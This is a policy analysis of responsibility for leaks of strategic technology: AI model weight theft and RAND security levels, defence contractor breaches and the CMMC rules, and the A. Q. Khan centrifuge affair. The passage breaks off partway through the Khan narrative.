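# Who should bear responsibility when a private firm's strategic technology leaks to rivals

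## What counts as a leak, and the four parts of responsibility

Private companies own much of the technology that states depend on for military and economic strength. They design fighter aircraft, make advanced computer chips, develop vaccines and train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Foreign competitors and governments want the same technology, and copying it usually costs far less than developing it. Governments have responded with secrecy rules, export controls, trade-secret law and inspections, in a mix that varies widely by industry. For AI, the youngest of these industries, the division of work between company and state is still in dispute.

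Suppose a foreign intelligence service breaks into an American AI company and copies its best model. The company has lost an asset that cost a fortune to build, and it sees itself as the victim of a crime. Its government complains that the company's poor security lost the country a strategic lead. The company replies that keeping out foreign spies is the government's job. The public had no say in how the model was protected, and may later face cyberattacks planned with help from the stolen model. All three can claim to be the injured party, but the company and the government also failed to prevent the theft.

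### Leaks and their routes

A leak is any unauthorised transfer of a firm's technical capability to a rival, whether a foreign firm or a foreign state. If a rival can now do what only the firm could do before, a leak has happened, even if no file changed hands.

An AI model's capability lies mostly in its weights, the numbers that training produces. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, explained why weights deserve more protection than a developer's other secrets. They combine the results of everything expensive in training, including data, computing power and improvements in method. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both leading models of their day. A thief pays none of these costs, but does need computing power to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly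 750 words). The thief also needs the model's architecture, the layout of its calculations, which may be possible to work out from the weights. Weights are also easier to guard than ideas. They fill terabytes, so moving them leaves traces, and few employees need to read them directly, whereas an engineer can memorise an architecture and leave with it.

RAND listed 38 techniques for stealing weights, and attackers have already used the vast majority of them against real systems of one kind or another. For the question of responsibility they fall into four routes:

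- **Outside intrusion.** Hackers exploit software flaws or stolen passwords, or someone gets physically into a data centre. Some of the tools are cheap: a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device.
- **Insiders.** A rival bribes or blackmails an employee, or gets its own candidate hired.
- **Suppliers and partners.** The attacker goes through a vendor that holds sensitive information, or through equipment and code that the firm has brought in from outside.
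- **Distillation.** The rival trains its own model on the outputs of the firm's model, and so acquires some of its abilities without touching the weights.

A company that guards one route well can still leak technology through another. Even with a faultless network, it can hire a spy, and its personnel department may have no way to recognise one.

Distillation is harder to classify than the other items on the list, because the firm sells the outputs in question to any paying customer. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones, which wrongs nobody. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026), three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accept that the technique is legitimate and useful in research. They object to companies that extract restricted capabilities on an industrial scale, in breach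 of the developers' terms of use. Whether a customer's distillation counts as a leak therefore depends on a contract that the developer itself wrote.

Lawful publication does not count as a leak, because the firm chose to release the technology. Some developers let anyone download their model weights, and RAND notes that there is then no value in securing particular copies. Such a release may be unwise and may benefit a rival state, but the dispute is over whether a firm should be free to publish, since nobody has failed to guard anything.

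### Four parts of responsibility

Responsibility for preventing leaks can mean four things. The first is setting the standard for how strong an attacker the protection must withstand. The second is paying for the guards, the engineers and the slower work that security brings, which may fall to the firm, its customers through higher prices, or the taxpayer. The third is checking that the protection exists, through anything from the firm's own signed statement to a government team that tries to break in. The fourth is answering for the loss when a leak happens anyway, by paying damages or a penalty, losing a licence or a contract, or simply suffering the harm.

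These parts can fall to different parties, and how they are divided affects each party's incentives. A government that sets a standard without paying for it has little reason to ask whether each measure is worth its price. If a firm pays and nobody checks what it does, it has a strong incentive to cut spending where the cuts won't be noticed.

In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied seven American security regimes, including those for nuclear plants, chemical facilities and health data, and identified four related elements: leadership and institutional capacity, security requirements, verification of compliance, and enforcement. Requirements and verification correspond to setting the standard and checking. Enforcement overlaps only partly with answering for a loss, since a regulator can fine a firm for a security lapse that caused no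 loss. They don't list paying as a separate element, although they consider the burden on industry when they compare regimes. It is separate here because the interests of the firm and the public diverge over the cost of security.

Someone always bears a loss, even where no law addresses it. Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, pointed out that when the victim is left to bear a loss, the state has in effect given the injurer a right not to be liable. If a stolen model harms a hospital and the hospital cannot sue anyone, the law has assigned that loss to the hospital.

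### Why a firm spends too little

Economists have a standard model of how much a firm should spend on guarding information, which Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, published when such work was still rare. A firm would lose a sum λ in a breach. An attack comes with probability *t* and, if the firm spends nothing extra, succeeds with probability *v*, so the expected loss is *t* × *v* × λ. Spending an amount *z* lowers the attacker's chance of success from *v* to *S*(*z*, *v*). Each further dollar helps less than the one before, and no finite sum brings the risk to zero. The firm's net benefit is the expected loss it avoids minus what it spends:

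[*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)] × *t*λ − *z*

It should stop at the point where one more dollar avoids only one more dollar of expected loss. For two broad families of the function *S*, Gordon and Loeb showed that this point is never above 37% of the expected loss, and in most cases is well below it. The figure is 1/*e*, rounded, and is easiest to derive when each extra dollar removes a constant proportion of the remaining risk, so that *S* = *v* × *e*^(−*kz*). Let *x* = *k* × *v* × *t*λ. The best spending is then ln(*x*)/*k*. As a share of the expected loss, this is ln(*x*)/*x*, which peaks at 1/*e* when *x* = *e*.

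A second result is less well known and more troubling for strategic technology. Under some plausible assumptions, the best level of security spending first rises with vulnerability and then falls, because very exposed information costs too much to protect. For a firm that faces a foreign intelligence service, it may therefore be rational to guard against criminals and largely give up on stopping spies.

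The sum λ covers only the firm's own loss. Harm to other people is an externality, a cost of a decision that falls on someone other than the one who decides. In 2015 Gordon and Loeb, with William Lucyshyn and Lei Zhou, extended the model to include outsiders' expected loss. They found that including it raises the socially best spending by at most 37% of that loss. Where outsiders stand to lose many times more than the firm does, the socially best spending could be far higher than the amount that is best for the firm alone.

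In a hypothetical example, a security measure costs $300 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of theft from 5% to 1%. A theft would cost the firm $2 billion and everyone else $50 billion.

| | Firm alone | Firm and everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the theft happens | $2bn | $52bn |
| Expected loss avoided each year | $80m | $2.08bn |
| Cost of the measure each year | $300m | $300m |
| Net result each year | −$220m | +$1.78bn |
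| Ceiling on sensible spending (37% of expected loss) | about $37m | about $960m |

The firm's managers make no mistake in declining the measure, even though society would buy it at several times the price. They would decide differently if the firm were ordered to install the measure, if it received a subsidy of at least $220 million a year, or if a rule made it pay at least $5.5 billion of other people's losses after a theft. Each of these remedies shifts a different part of responsibility.

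The conclusion does not depend much on the exact figure of $50 billion, because the measure would be worth its cost to society unless the figure fell by almost nine-tenths, to below $5.5 billion. Some people think the harm is small or speculative, and Mitch and colleagues concede that AI, unlike nuclear energy, offers little precedent for a private security lapse that caused great harm to society. They also give the case for leaving firms alone, which is that developers already have commercial and reputational reasons to protect their property, and many have the money and skill to do it. But they add that developers are racing each other. A laboratory that slows down to secure its systems may lose ground to one that does not, so each has less reason to invest in security if it expects the others to hold back. The Council of Economic Advisers had already told the White House, in *The Cost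 of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018), that externalities may lead private firms to rationally underinvest in cybersecurity.

Gordon and Loeb say they did not intend their model for national assets or potentially catastrophic losses, because it assumes a decision-maker who is indifferent between a certain loss and a gamble with the same average loss. Few people are indifferent when the gamble includes a catastrophe. The model is therefore a fair guide to what the firm will do on its own account, but the 37% ceiling is probably too low for what society should spend to protect the most dangerous technology.

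### The cheapest cost avoider

If the firm will not buy enough protection unprompted, whether it should bear the whole loss depends on who could have prevented the theft at the least expense. This idea comes from Guido Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), which Coleman, in *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents*, ranks as the most important book on tort theory (the theory of compensation for wrongful harm) in half a century. Calabresi proposed placing the cost of an accident on the "cheapest cost avoider", who then compares the cost of prevention with the cost of the accident and prevents the accidents worth preventing.

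Strictly, the cheapest avoider of a model's theft is the thief, who could simply not steal it. But a court can seldom make a foreign intelligence service pay, so the choice is between the firm and its own government. The test gives no single answer here, because each is the cheapest avoider of part of the risk. The firm controls the building, the network and the list of employees with access. The state knows which hacking groups are active and what they want, and it can check job applicants against records that no company may see.

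*Least-Cost Avoidance* (Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa, 2007) explains why this matters. The test suits accidents where either party could take care but only one should, as when two bystanders on opposite banks see someone drowning in a river. It fits badly when one party's precautions make the other's more valuable. A warning from an intelligence agency does little for a firm with nobody on duty to act on it, and a vigilant security team does better when it knows whom to look for.

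Even where one party's effort could replace the other's, both do too little if neither knows which of them can prevent the harm at lower cost. Care by either lowers the expected liability of both, so each relies on the other. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa find that regulation works better than liability in this situation, because a fine for breaking a rule of conduct applies whether or not an accident follows. They assume an ideal regulator and set aside the risk that industry captures it. With strategic technology, the regulator is also part of the government, one of the two parties, and no one fines the government when it fails to pass on a warning, though it can fine a company for a missing lock.

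When it is unclear who could avoid a loss most cheaply, Calabresi and Melamed would place the cost on the party that can most easily induce the cheapest avoider to act. That seems to favour placing more of the burden on the state, since a legislature can order a firm to build a vault, while a firm cannot order an intelligence service to share its files. However, a government that bears the loss passes it on to taxpayers, which gives the firm's managers no added incentive to prevent leaks. The alternative is to share the loss. *Sharing Residual Liability* (Carbonara, Guerra and Parisi, 2016) observes that the law has traditionally put residual liability, the loss that remains when everyone has taken proper care, wholly on one side, and examines the merits and limits of sharing it. When the attackers are among the strongest, this residual loss may be most of the total.

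Calabresi's test is more workable if it is read as applying to each task separately. The firm should then do the tasks it can do most cheaply, and the state should do the rest. This requires a way to determine where the firm's task ends.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's scale offers one, because it ranks protection by the attacker it should stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below.

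| Level | Attacker it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs: hobbyist hackers, and more experienced ones who attack at random |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who look for easy targets and spend moderate effort on any one of them |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, well-funded terrorist groups and disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies in their standard operations, of which the top states can run more than a hundred a year |
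| SL5 | The most capable states in the handful of operations to which they give top priority |

The requirements rise steeply with each level. SL2 is mostly good practice applied without gaps, and it does not cover insiders. SL3 does, by cutting the number of people with access to the weights and letting them work only through software that makes copying hard. It also requires two independent layers of defence, while SL4 requires four and SL5 requires eight. At SL5, all weights except those in production use are kept on a network with no outside connection.

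RAND offered these lists of measures as benchmarks and said explicitly that they are not a compliance regime. The experts RAND interviewed largely agreed about the lower levels but disagreed sharply about the upper ones. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against every attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

Moving from SL3 to SL4 means defending against foreign intelligence services as well as criminals and insiders. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that both companies are at or just below SL3. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community. A company could not comply on its own with a law that simply ordered it to reach SL5,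 however large the fine.

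## Defence contractors: stolen aircraft designs and the duty to protect them

Private companies design and build most American weapons, so the plans for a fighter aircraft are stored on corporate computers as well as government ones. The US Department of Defense, the companies' main customer, has spent several decades developing strict security rules for classified documents and looser ones for sensitive but unclassified documents. In the best-documented thefts, the hackers took mainly unclassified documents.

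### Su Bin and the aircraft files

Su Bin, a Chinese citizen with a home in Canada, ran a company that supplied aviation equipment. In the US Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement for Defendant Su Bin*, he admitted that from October 2008 to May 2014 he conspired with two people in China to break into American companies' networks and take military data out of the country. Prosecutors described the two as Chinese military officers.

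Su supplied knowledge of the industry. He told the officers which companies and executives to target. One officer broke into the companies' computers and emailed Su lists of the files he could see. Su marked the ones worth stealing, picking out 146 files and folders from one list of 1,467 pages. He also translated stolen material into Chinese, showed some of it to experts in China and edited reports that explained its value. He hoped to make money by selling the material.

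The group's main target at Boeing was the C-17, a military transport aircraft, and Boeing's servers held files detailed enough to make the plane's parts. According to Softpedia's *Two co-conspirators doing the hacking have not been identified*, investigators found a document in which the thieves claimed to have taken 65 gigabytes, in 630,000 files and 85,000 folders. Prosecutors later wrote of 85,000 files, possibly confusing files with folders. Either way, the figure comes from the thieves, who had an interest in making the haul sound large.

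Other stolen files included a training presentation on the F-22 fighter's missile launcher, which helps the aircraft stay stealthy by ejecting missiles from inside it. The flight test plan for another fighter, the F-35, was also stolen. It covered how many test aircraft the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, would build, what it would test and with which instruments. Skilled employees had spent nearly 60,000 hours on the plan, according to the US Department of Justice's *Government's Response to Defendant Su Bin's Position with Respect to Sentencing* (2016).

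American sentencing rules base the punishment partly on the victim's loss, so the court needed a dollar estimate. The colonel who ran the C-17 programme estimated the cost of writing just seven of the stolen technical manuals at about $1.9 million, or $1.5 million on the most cautious assumptions. Su's expert put it at $742,000. None of these figures measured what the designs were worth to China's air force, or what it might cost the United States to respond. Prosecutors asked for 57 months in prison. Judge Christina Snyder imposed 46 months and a $10,000 fine, according to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Conspired to Hack into U.S. Defense Contractors' Computer Systems*.

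Prosecutors did not indict the two officers in the case. Boeing and Lockheed Martin appear in the court papers as victims. Lockheed's precautions came up in the sentencing brief only because information must have had reasonable protection to count as a trade secret. Prosecutors did not know which company the hackers had stolen some files from, because contractors and subcontractors on the same aircraft hold copies of the same documents. A rule that made the careless company pay would therefore have been hard to apply.

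How much the thefts helped China is also uncertain. At a Senate hearing in September 2015, Senator Joe Manchin said that two Chinese fighters were "pretty much mirroring" the F-22 and F-35. A resemblance proves little, but *Chinese Man Pleads Guilty to Stealing US Military Aircraft Data* (2016) reports that Deputy Defense Secretary Bob Work conceded that stolen contractor data had helped China develop systems. Work added that "we have hardened our systems."

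### The subcontractor in Adelaide

In July 2016, the month of Su's sentencing, someone broke into an aerospace engineering firm in Adelaide, Australia. The firm had about 50 employees and was a subcontractor four levels below the main defence contractors. The intruder took about 30 gigabytes of data on the F-35, the P-8 patrol aircraft, the C-130 transport plane, a guided bomb and several Australian naval ships.

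iTnews' *Hacked Aussie defence firm lost fighter jet, bomb, ship plans* reports how Mitchell Clarke of the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, described the break-in at a conference. The intruder entered through a helpdesk server with outdated software. Every Windows machine in the firm had the same local administrator password, so stealing it once gave access to all of them. The intruder compressed the files, put them in a folder anyone on the internet could reach, and downloaded them. Clarke suspected a state-sponsored group, but the method did not require a state's resources. First5000's *Adelaide defence firm hacked for F35 data* adds that the firm used default passwords and had not updated its software for a year. The ordinary good practice that RAND places at SL2 might have stopped this attempt, though a determined state could have tried a more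 advanced method.

The firm, which had one IT employee, had passed vetting under ITAR, the American arms export rules, but Clarke said the vetting was not particularly thorough. The main contractors were better placed to see the danger. They could have asked what security their suppliers' suppliers had, or let small firms view drawings on a central system instead of storing copies on their own servers. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *ACSC Threat Report 2017* (2017) recommended writing security measures into contracts when companies outsource work.

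Governments also lost time. A partner organisation, which Clarke did not name, knew about the intrusion in July but took until November to resolve the legal and regulatory obstacles to telling Australia. When officials arrived at the firm, the staff suspected a scam and rang the agencies' hotlines, whose operators did not know about the visit. A faster warning could have shortened the intrusion, but it would not have protected anything taken in the first days.

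As far as is publicly known, nobody was formally held responsible for the loss. ARN's *Aussie contractor hack saw Joint Strike Fighter plans stolen* reports that Christopher Pyne, the defence industry minister, stressed that the data was commercial and unclassified and said he did not know who had taken it. InnovationAus' *No charges laid for cyber attacks* reports that police brought no charges over that year's serious cyber incidents. Clarke argued against a "witch-hunt" inside breached companies, on the grounds that any firm with valuable data will eventually be breached. His approach makes it easier for investigators to get honest answers, but a firm that expects no penalty has less reason to improve its security, for example by hiring a second IT employee.

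### Classified work: the National Industrial Security Program

The government supervises classified documents much more closely. President George H. W. Bush created the National Industrial Security Program in 1993 to replace the differing rules that agencies had set for contractors who handle government secrets. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) runs the program for the Pentagon and many civilian agencies, and oversees roughly 12,500 sites.

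A company can join only if a government agency or an already cleared contractor sponsors it because a particular job requires access to classified information. DCSA then examines the company. The company's most senior managers and every employee who will handle classified material must obtain personal security clearances, and even cleared employees may see only what their jobs require. The government carries out the background investigations and pays for them.

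DCSA also looks at who owns the company. An applicant must disclose any foreign holder of 5% or more of its shares, along with foreign debts, income and directors. If foreigners could influence the company, it must limit that influence before it gets a clearance. For a small foreign stake, a board resolution that excludes the investor from classified matters may be enough. A foreign-controlled company usually needs a special security agreement, which puts cleared American outsiders on the board and restricts what the parent company can see. BAE Systems, a British firm, runs its American subsidiary this way. A proxy agreement, the strictest common arrangement, gives nearly all control to cleared American citizens and leaves the owner little beyond the profits.

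Once cleared, the company must appoint a security officer, run a programme to detect insider threats, and get DCSA's authorisation for any computer system that will process classified information. It must also report suspicious contacts and any loss or suspected compromise of classified material. DCSA inspects each site and rates it on a five-step scale from superior to unsatisfactory. If inspectors find serious weaknesses, DCSA can suspend or revoke the company's clearance, and a firm that depends on classified contracts may not survive this. The threat of losing future work is a strong deterrent, but it does not compensate the country for secrets already lost.

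The government pays for much of defence contractors' security. Federal purchasing rules count guards, protective equipment and the cost of meeting military security requirements as allowable costs. Under a contract that reimburses costs, the firm charges the government for the contract's share of its security costs. Under a fixed-price contract, it must estimate those costs in its bid and bear any overrun itself. Contractors therefore recover most of what they spend on security if most of their work is for the government and they price it correctly. A company that sells mainly to civilian customers can pass only part of the expense on to the government.

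Even this regime has not stopped leaks by insiders. Chi Mak, an engineer with a secret clearance at a naval contractor in California, received more than 24 years in prison in 2008 for conspiring to send naval technology to China. The documents in his case were export-controlled but unclassified, so the rules for classified material did not cover them, although his clearance had given his employer a reason to trust him with them.

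### Unclassified work: a clause in the contract

The C-17 manuals and the F-35 test plan carried export-control markings, and the Adelaide files were unclassified. The Pentagon now protects such material mainly through a contract clause from the defence purchasing regulations, DFARS 252.204-7012, an early version of which dates from 2013. The clause appears in most defence contracts, except those for off-the-shelf products, and a contractor must pass it on to any subcontractor that receives the sensitive information.

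Under the clause, the contractor must provide "adequate security", meaning protection in proportion to the likelihood and consequences of a loss. The firm's own computer systems must have at least the controls in NIST SP 800-171, a publication of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. The version used for contracts has 110 requirements in 14 groups. A firm must, for example, limit each user to the data needed for the job, ask for more than a password at login, encrypt sensitive files and keep records that can reveal an intruder. It must also write a system security plan that explains how it meets each requirement. Contractors had until 31 December 2017 to comply.

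These requirements protect against common attacks. NIST wrote a supplement, SP 800-172, with stronger measures for information that the most persistent and capable hackers are likely to want, but most contractors have no duty to apply it. The government therefore ordinarily requires much less protection than contractors would need against hackers as capable as those Su Bin worked with.

A firm that discovers a cyber incident affecting the information or the system holding it must report the incident to the Pentagon within 72 hours. It must also look for signs of what the intruder reached, send any malicious software it isolates to the Pentagon's cybercrime centre, and keep images of the affected machines for at least 90 days in case the government wants to examine them. A subcontractor reports directly to the government and gives the company above it the incident's reference number. Without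 direct reporting, a small firm in a long supply chain might tell only its customer.

Under the accompanying regulations, a reported incident is not by itself evidence that the contractor failed to provide adequate security. This is reasonable, because a first-rate intelligence service can defeat a careful company. Without the rule, a firm might choose not to look hard for intruders. Officials may still consider the incident as part of a wider assessment of the firm's compliance.

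Until 2020, hardly anyone checked whether contractors met the 110 security requirements. Submitting a bid counted as a promise to implement them, and the Pentagon generally took the company's word. A firm could also list the controls it lacked and promise to add them later, with no deadline. In 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general audited nine contractors and found that they did not consistently meet the requirements, including basic ones such as strong passwords and multi-step logins.

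By then the weakness had already led to a serious loss. In January and February 2018, within weeks of the compliance deadline, Chinese government hackers took 614 gigabytes of data from a contractor working on undersea warfare for the US Navy. American officials told the *Washington Post* that the material included plans for a supersonic anti-ship missile. The contractor had kept the material on an unclassified network.

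From November 2020 the Pentagon required contractors to assess themselves and file a score. A firm starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each requirement it has not met, depending on the requirement's importance, so the lowest possible score is −203. Government assessors checked a small minority of firms. The new rule set no minimum score, so a firm with a very low score could still bid if it reported that score honestly.

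### When a false statement costs money

The main penalty for a dishonest report comes from the False Claims Act, which Congress passed in 1863 to punish suppliers who cheated the Union army. A company that makes a false claim for federal money, either knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth, owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. An employee can bring the case on the government's behalf and keep between 15% and 30% of the money recovered, which gives employees a reason to check what their managers have signed.

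The government argues that it paid for secure work and received insecure work, so it does not have to show that anyone stole anything. In October 2021 the Justice Department began using the False Claims Act systematically against poor cybersecurity. Three settlements from 2025 show the range of cases.

MORSECORP, a contractor in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with Army and Air Force contracts, paid $4.6 million. In January 2021 it reported a score of 104 out of 110. In July 2022 a consultant it had hired put the true score at −142 and found that the firm had fully implemented only 22% of the controls. The company did not correct the score until June 2023, three months after federal investigators subpoenaed it. The whistleblower received $851,000.

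Raytheon, its parent company RTX, and Nightwing, which had since bought the business concerned, paid $8.4 million to settle government allegations that between 2015 and 2021 Raytheon had used a non-compliant internal system, which lacked a system security plan, for unclassified work on 29 defence contracts and subcontracts. The Justice Department did not allege a theft. A former director of engineering brought the case and received about $1.5 million. RTX had sales of about $80 billion in 2024, an average of more than $8.4 million an hour.

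The third case came closer to a leak. Aero Turbine, a Californian company that maintains aircraft engines, and its private equity owner, Gallant Capital, paid $1.75 million. They had not implemented all the required controls and had let a software company based in Egypt receive files with sensitive defence information. The government gave them credit for disclosing the problem themselves and cooperating. Gallant's inclusion matters because owners decide how much a small company can spend on security.

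These sums punish dishonesty towards the customer and have little to do with the harm a leak could cause, so careless firms can escape them by being candid. If MORSECORP had reported −142 from the start, it might have lost business, but there would have been no false score to support a claim. The Act also depends heavily on employees who understand the security rules and are willing to risk their careers. A 50-person firm with one IT employee may have no such person.

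### Certification, and its suspension

In 2019 the Pentagon launched the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), its larger response to weak attestation. The programme's main purpose is to verify existing security measures before a company wins a contract, and it adds few new ones for most firms.

CMMC has three levels. Level 1 covers basic contract information and has 15 simple requirements, which the firm checks itself each year. Level 2 covers more sensitive information and uses the 110 requirements of SP 800-171. A few firms at this level may assess themselves, while the rest need an assessment by an accredited outside organisation every three years. Level 3 adds 24 requirements from SP 800-172 and an inspection by government staff. At every level, one of the firm's senior officials must confirm each year that it still complies, and a false confirmation can lead to a False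 Claims Act case. A firm at Level 2 can get a temporary pass with 88 points if the missing controls are not among the most important, but it must add them within 180 days.

The Pentagon planned to introduce all this in four phases.

| Phase | Planned start | Main new requirement | After July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 November 2025 | Self-assessment at Level 1 or 2 | In force |
| 2 | 10 November 2026 | Outside certification at Level 2 | Suspended |
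| 3 | 10 November 2027 | Government inspection at Level 3 | Paused |
| 4 | 10 November 2028 | CMMC in all contracts that qualify | Paused |

On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon suspended Phase 2 of its cyber audit rule and paused the later milestones. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Pentagon pauses the cyber audit rule that was pushing small suppliers out* that more than 100,000 companies needed an outside assessment, but only roughly 100 accredited assessors could give one. To reach every company within a certificate's three-year term, each assessor would have had to complete more than 300 assessments a year. "So the math just simply doesn't math," said Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer. Even the 77,000 or so companies that the Pentagon had expected when it wrote the rules would have been far too many.

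The announcement paused only the outside audits and certificates, according to Steptoe's *Department of War Pauses CMMC Phase II Implementation* (2026), a law firm's analysis. Contractors must still assess themselves, protect the data and report incidents under the 7012 clause. During the pause, the US Department of War relies on those self-assessments and selected government inspections. Most companies therefore check their own compliance, subject to liability under the False Claims Act.

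### Who can afford the standard

Contractors had complained about cost from the start. The Pentagon estimated in its own rulemaking that a Level 2 certificate would cost a small company nearly $105,000 over three years and a larger one about $118,000, so a machine shop pays almost as much as a company a hundred times bigger. These figures exclude the cost of installing the controls. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) cites an estimate that compliance would cost small businesses more than $7 billion, and reports that government research projected that many firms would leave the defence industry.

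Officials long answered complaints about cost by saying that the 110 requirements had been binding since the end of 2017, so companies had already accepted the duty and perhaps already claimed to meet it. For that reason, when the Pentagon finalised the CMMC rules in 2024, it included the cost of the assessments in its estimate but not the cost of the controls. Firms could also recover security spending through their prices. The US Department of War offers small suppliers free training and tools through a service called Project Spectrum.

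The argument about old duties is hard to fault under contract law, but small firms may never have been able to afford those duties. Cost recovery doesn't help much at the bottom of a supply chain either. A subcontractor four levels down sells to another company at a negotiated price, and that customer may choose a cheaper rival. The government can reimburse a main contractor's overhead without any of the money reaching the subcontractor with the outdated server.

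By July 2026 the Pentagon had largely accepted the objection. Its request for comments drew more than 1,100 responses, over half of which favoured a pause and some reform (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*). Davies said the programme had hit small and medium-sized businesses "inappropriately hard". Contractors also blamed the government for marking documents inconsistently, which leaves them unsure what they must protect. Universities that do defence research wanted more flexible requirements and better access to the Pentagon's experts (Cummings, 2026, *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review*).

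Assessors asked how the Pentagon would now prove that contractors follow the rules, and Davies acknowledged that this was unresolved. The assessors have a financial interest in the answer, but their question is fair after MORSECORP. *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) reports on August surveys by two companies that sell security services to contractors. The surveys found that firms were growing more confident, but their ability to prove compliance lagged behind.

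Davies's deeper objection was that a certificate shows a firm's condition on one day, while attackers keep changing their methods. She wanted checks that keep pace with the threat. She also pointed out that CMMC focuses on data and does not cover the machinery on a supplier's production line. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that in late October the Pentagon's reform task force outlined short- and medium-term steps to fix the programme. Many contractors have carried on with CMMC regardless. In a survey by Redspin, a company that itself assesses contractors, most respondents had a Level 2 certificate or were still working towards one, according to MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*.

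### Did the rules reduce theft?

No public evidence shows that the rules worked. Work claimed in 2015 that the Pentagon had "hardened" its systems, but the Navy contractor lost its 614 gigabytes more than two years later. The US Department of War still describes attacks on its contractors as increasingly frequent and complex. This does not prove that the rules failed, since the attackers have improved too and thefts might have been worse without the rules.

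Counting incidents would not show whether the security requirements reduce theft, because a reporting duty raises the number of known incidents even if thefts fall, and victims often cannot tell what they have lost. Clarke said his team frequently finished an investigation without knowing what the intruder had taken, if anything. In Adelaide, the team learned the source of the stolen data only because a command happened to remain in a server's memory. To measure the effect, the Pentagon would need to compare break-ins at firms with high and low verified scores, which would require far more outside assessments than it has.

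The better argument for the rules comes from how the known attacks worked. Updated software and separate administrator passwords would have closed the route the Adelaide intruder used, and SP 800-171 requires firms to fix known flaws and control privileged accounts. These measures probably stop some thefts and make others slower and more expensive. They seem much less likely to stop a military hacking unit with years to spend and an expert like Su choosing which files to steal. CMMC's Level 3 is meant for that kind of attacker, but the Pentagon expected it to cover only about 1,500 companies, and its start date is now on hold.

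## Nuclear technology: the centrifuge leak and the limit of an operator's duty

Most nuclear power plants run on uranium that contains a higher proportion of the isotope uranium-235 than natural uranium does. A gas centrifuge produces this enriched uranium by spinning uranium gas so fast that the heavier uranium-238 drifts outwards, leaving the gas near the centre slightly richer in uranium-235. Because each centrifuge adds so little, an enrichment plant links thousands of them. The same technology can enrich uranium enough for a bomb, so a centrifuge design is both a commercial secret and a weapons secret.

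In the early 1970s Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands set up Urenco, a consortium to enrich uranium commercially, with a plant at Almelo in the eastern Netherlands. Some of the Dutch development work went to FDO, an Amsterdam engineering firm that belonged to the industrial group VMF/Stork. FDO was a private company, but it worked on the centrifuge for the Dutch government.

### What Khan took

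Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had studied in Delft and Leuven, joined FDO in 1972. He worked with centrifuge designs there, and in late 1974 he spent about two weeks at Almelo translating German technical documents. Around the end of 1975 he left for Pakistan, where he later ran the country's enrichment project. In February 2004 he admitted selling nuclear technology to North Korea, Libya and Iran, according to Kernenergie in Nederland, a Dutch website on the history of nuclear power.

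The Dutch government had a group of civil servants, the Bos working group, investigate. Their secret report, *Investigative report Kahn-affair (1979)* (2005), became public only decades later, with the names of people and companies blacked out. In the version that parliament received in 1980, the group said it could not prove beyond doubt that Khan had deliberately taken secrets or passed them to a foreign power, but found it plausible that Pakistan had gained from him (Kernenergie in Nederland, *Kamer krijgt zeer gekuiste versie van Khan-rapport*). That version left out the 4-M, an advanced centrifuge then under development. The secret version had recorded in July 1979 that Khan had access to it.

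Dutch politicians still disagreed about what Khan had taken with him when the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, debated the affair in January 2006. Laurens Jan Brinkhorst, the economics minister, said Khan had probably taken no blueprints. He thought Khan had reconstructed the machines from memory and from what he knew about Urenco's suppliers. Farah Karimi, a Green member, replied that international inspectors had found drawings in Iran that matched Dutch ones. Brinkhorst denied this. Stop Wapenhandel, a Dutch group that campaigns against the arms trade, cites experts who saw features of the 4-M in Pakistan's P-1 centrifuge. Khan probably took incomplete designs, since he later wrote to former colleagues for missing details.

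His knowledge of suppliers was useful straight away. A declassified American cable held by the National Security Archive relays a student newspaper's report that in 1976 Van Doorne Transmissie, a company in Tilburg, had sent Pakistan 6,200 steel tubes suitable for centrifuges, without an export licence.

### Who knew, and when

Frits Veerman, a technical photographer at FDO, became suspicious of Khan while Khan still worked there. The Dutch interior ministry's report, *Onderzoek benadeling Veerman* (Ministerie van BZK, 2021), reconstructs his warnings from surviving records. By Veerman's account, Khan asked him in mid-1975 to photograph centrifuge drawings at Khan's home. Veerman made two anonymous calls to FDO's parent company that year and told a director's secretary that he suspected a foreign colleague. The ministry could not establish whether he gave Khan's name. In September 1976, after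 Khan had left, Veerman described his suspicions in detail to the parent company's management, with an officer of the BVD, the Dutch security service, present.

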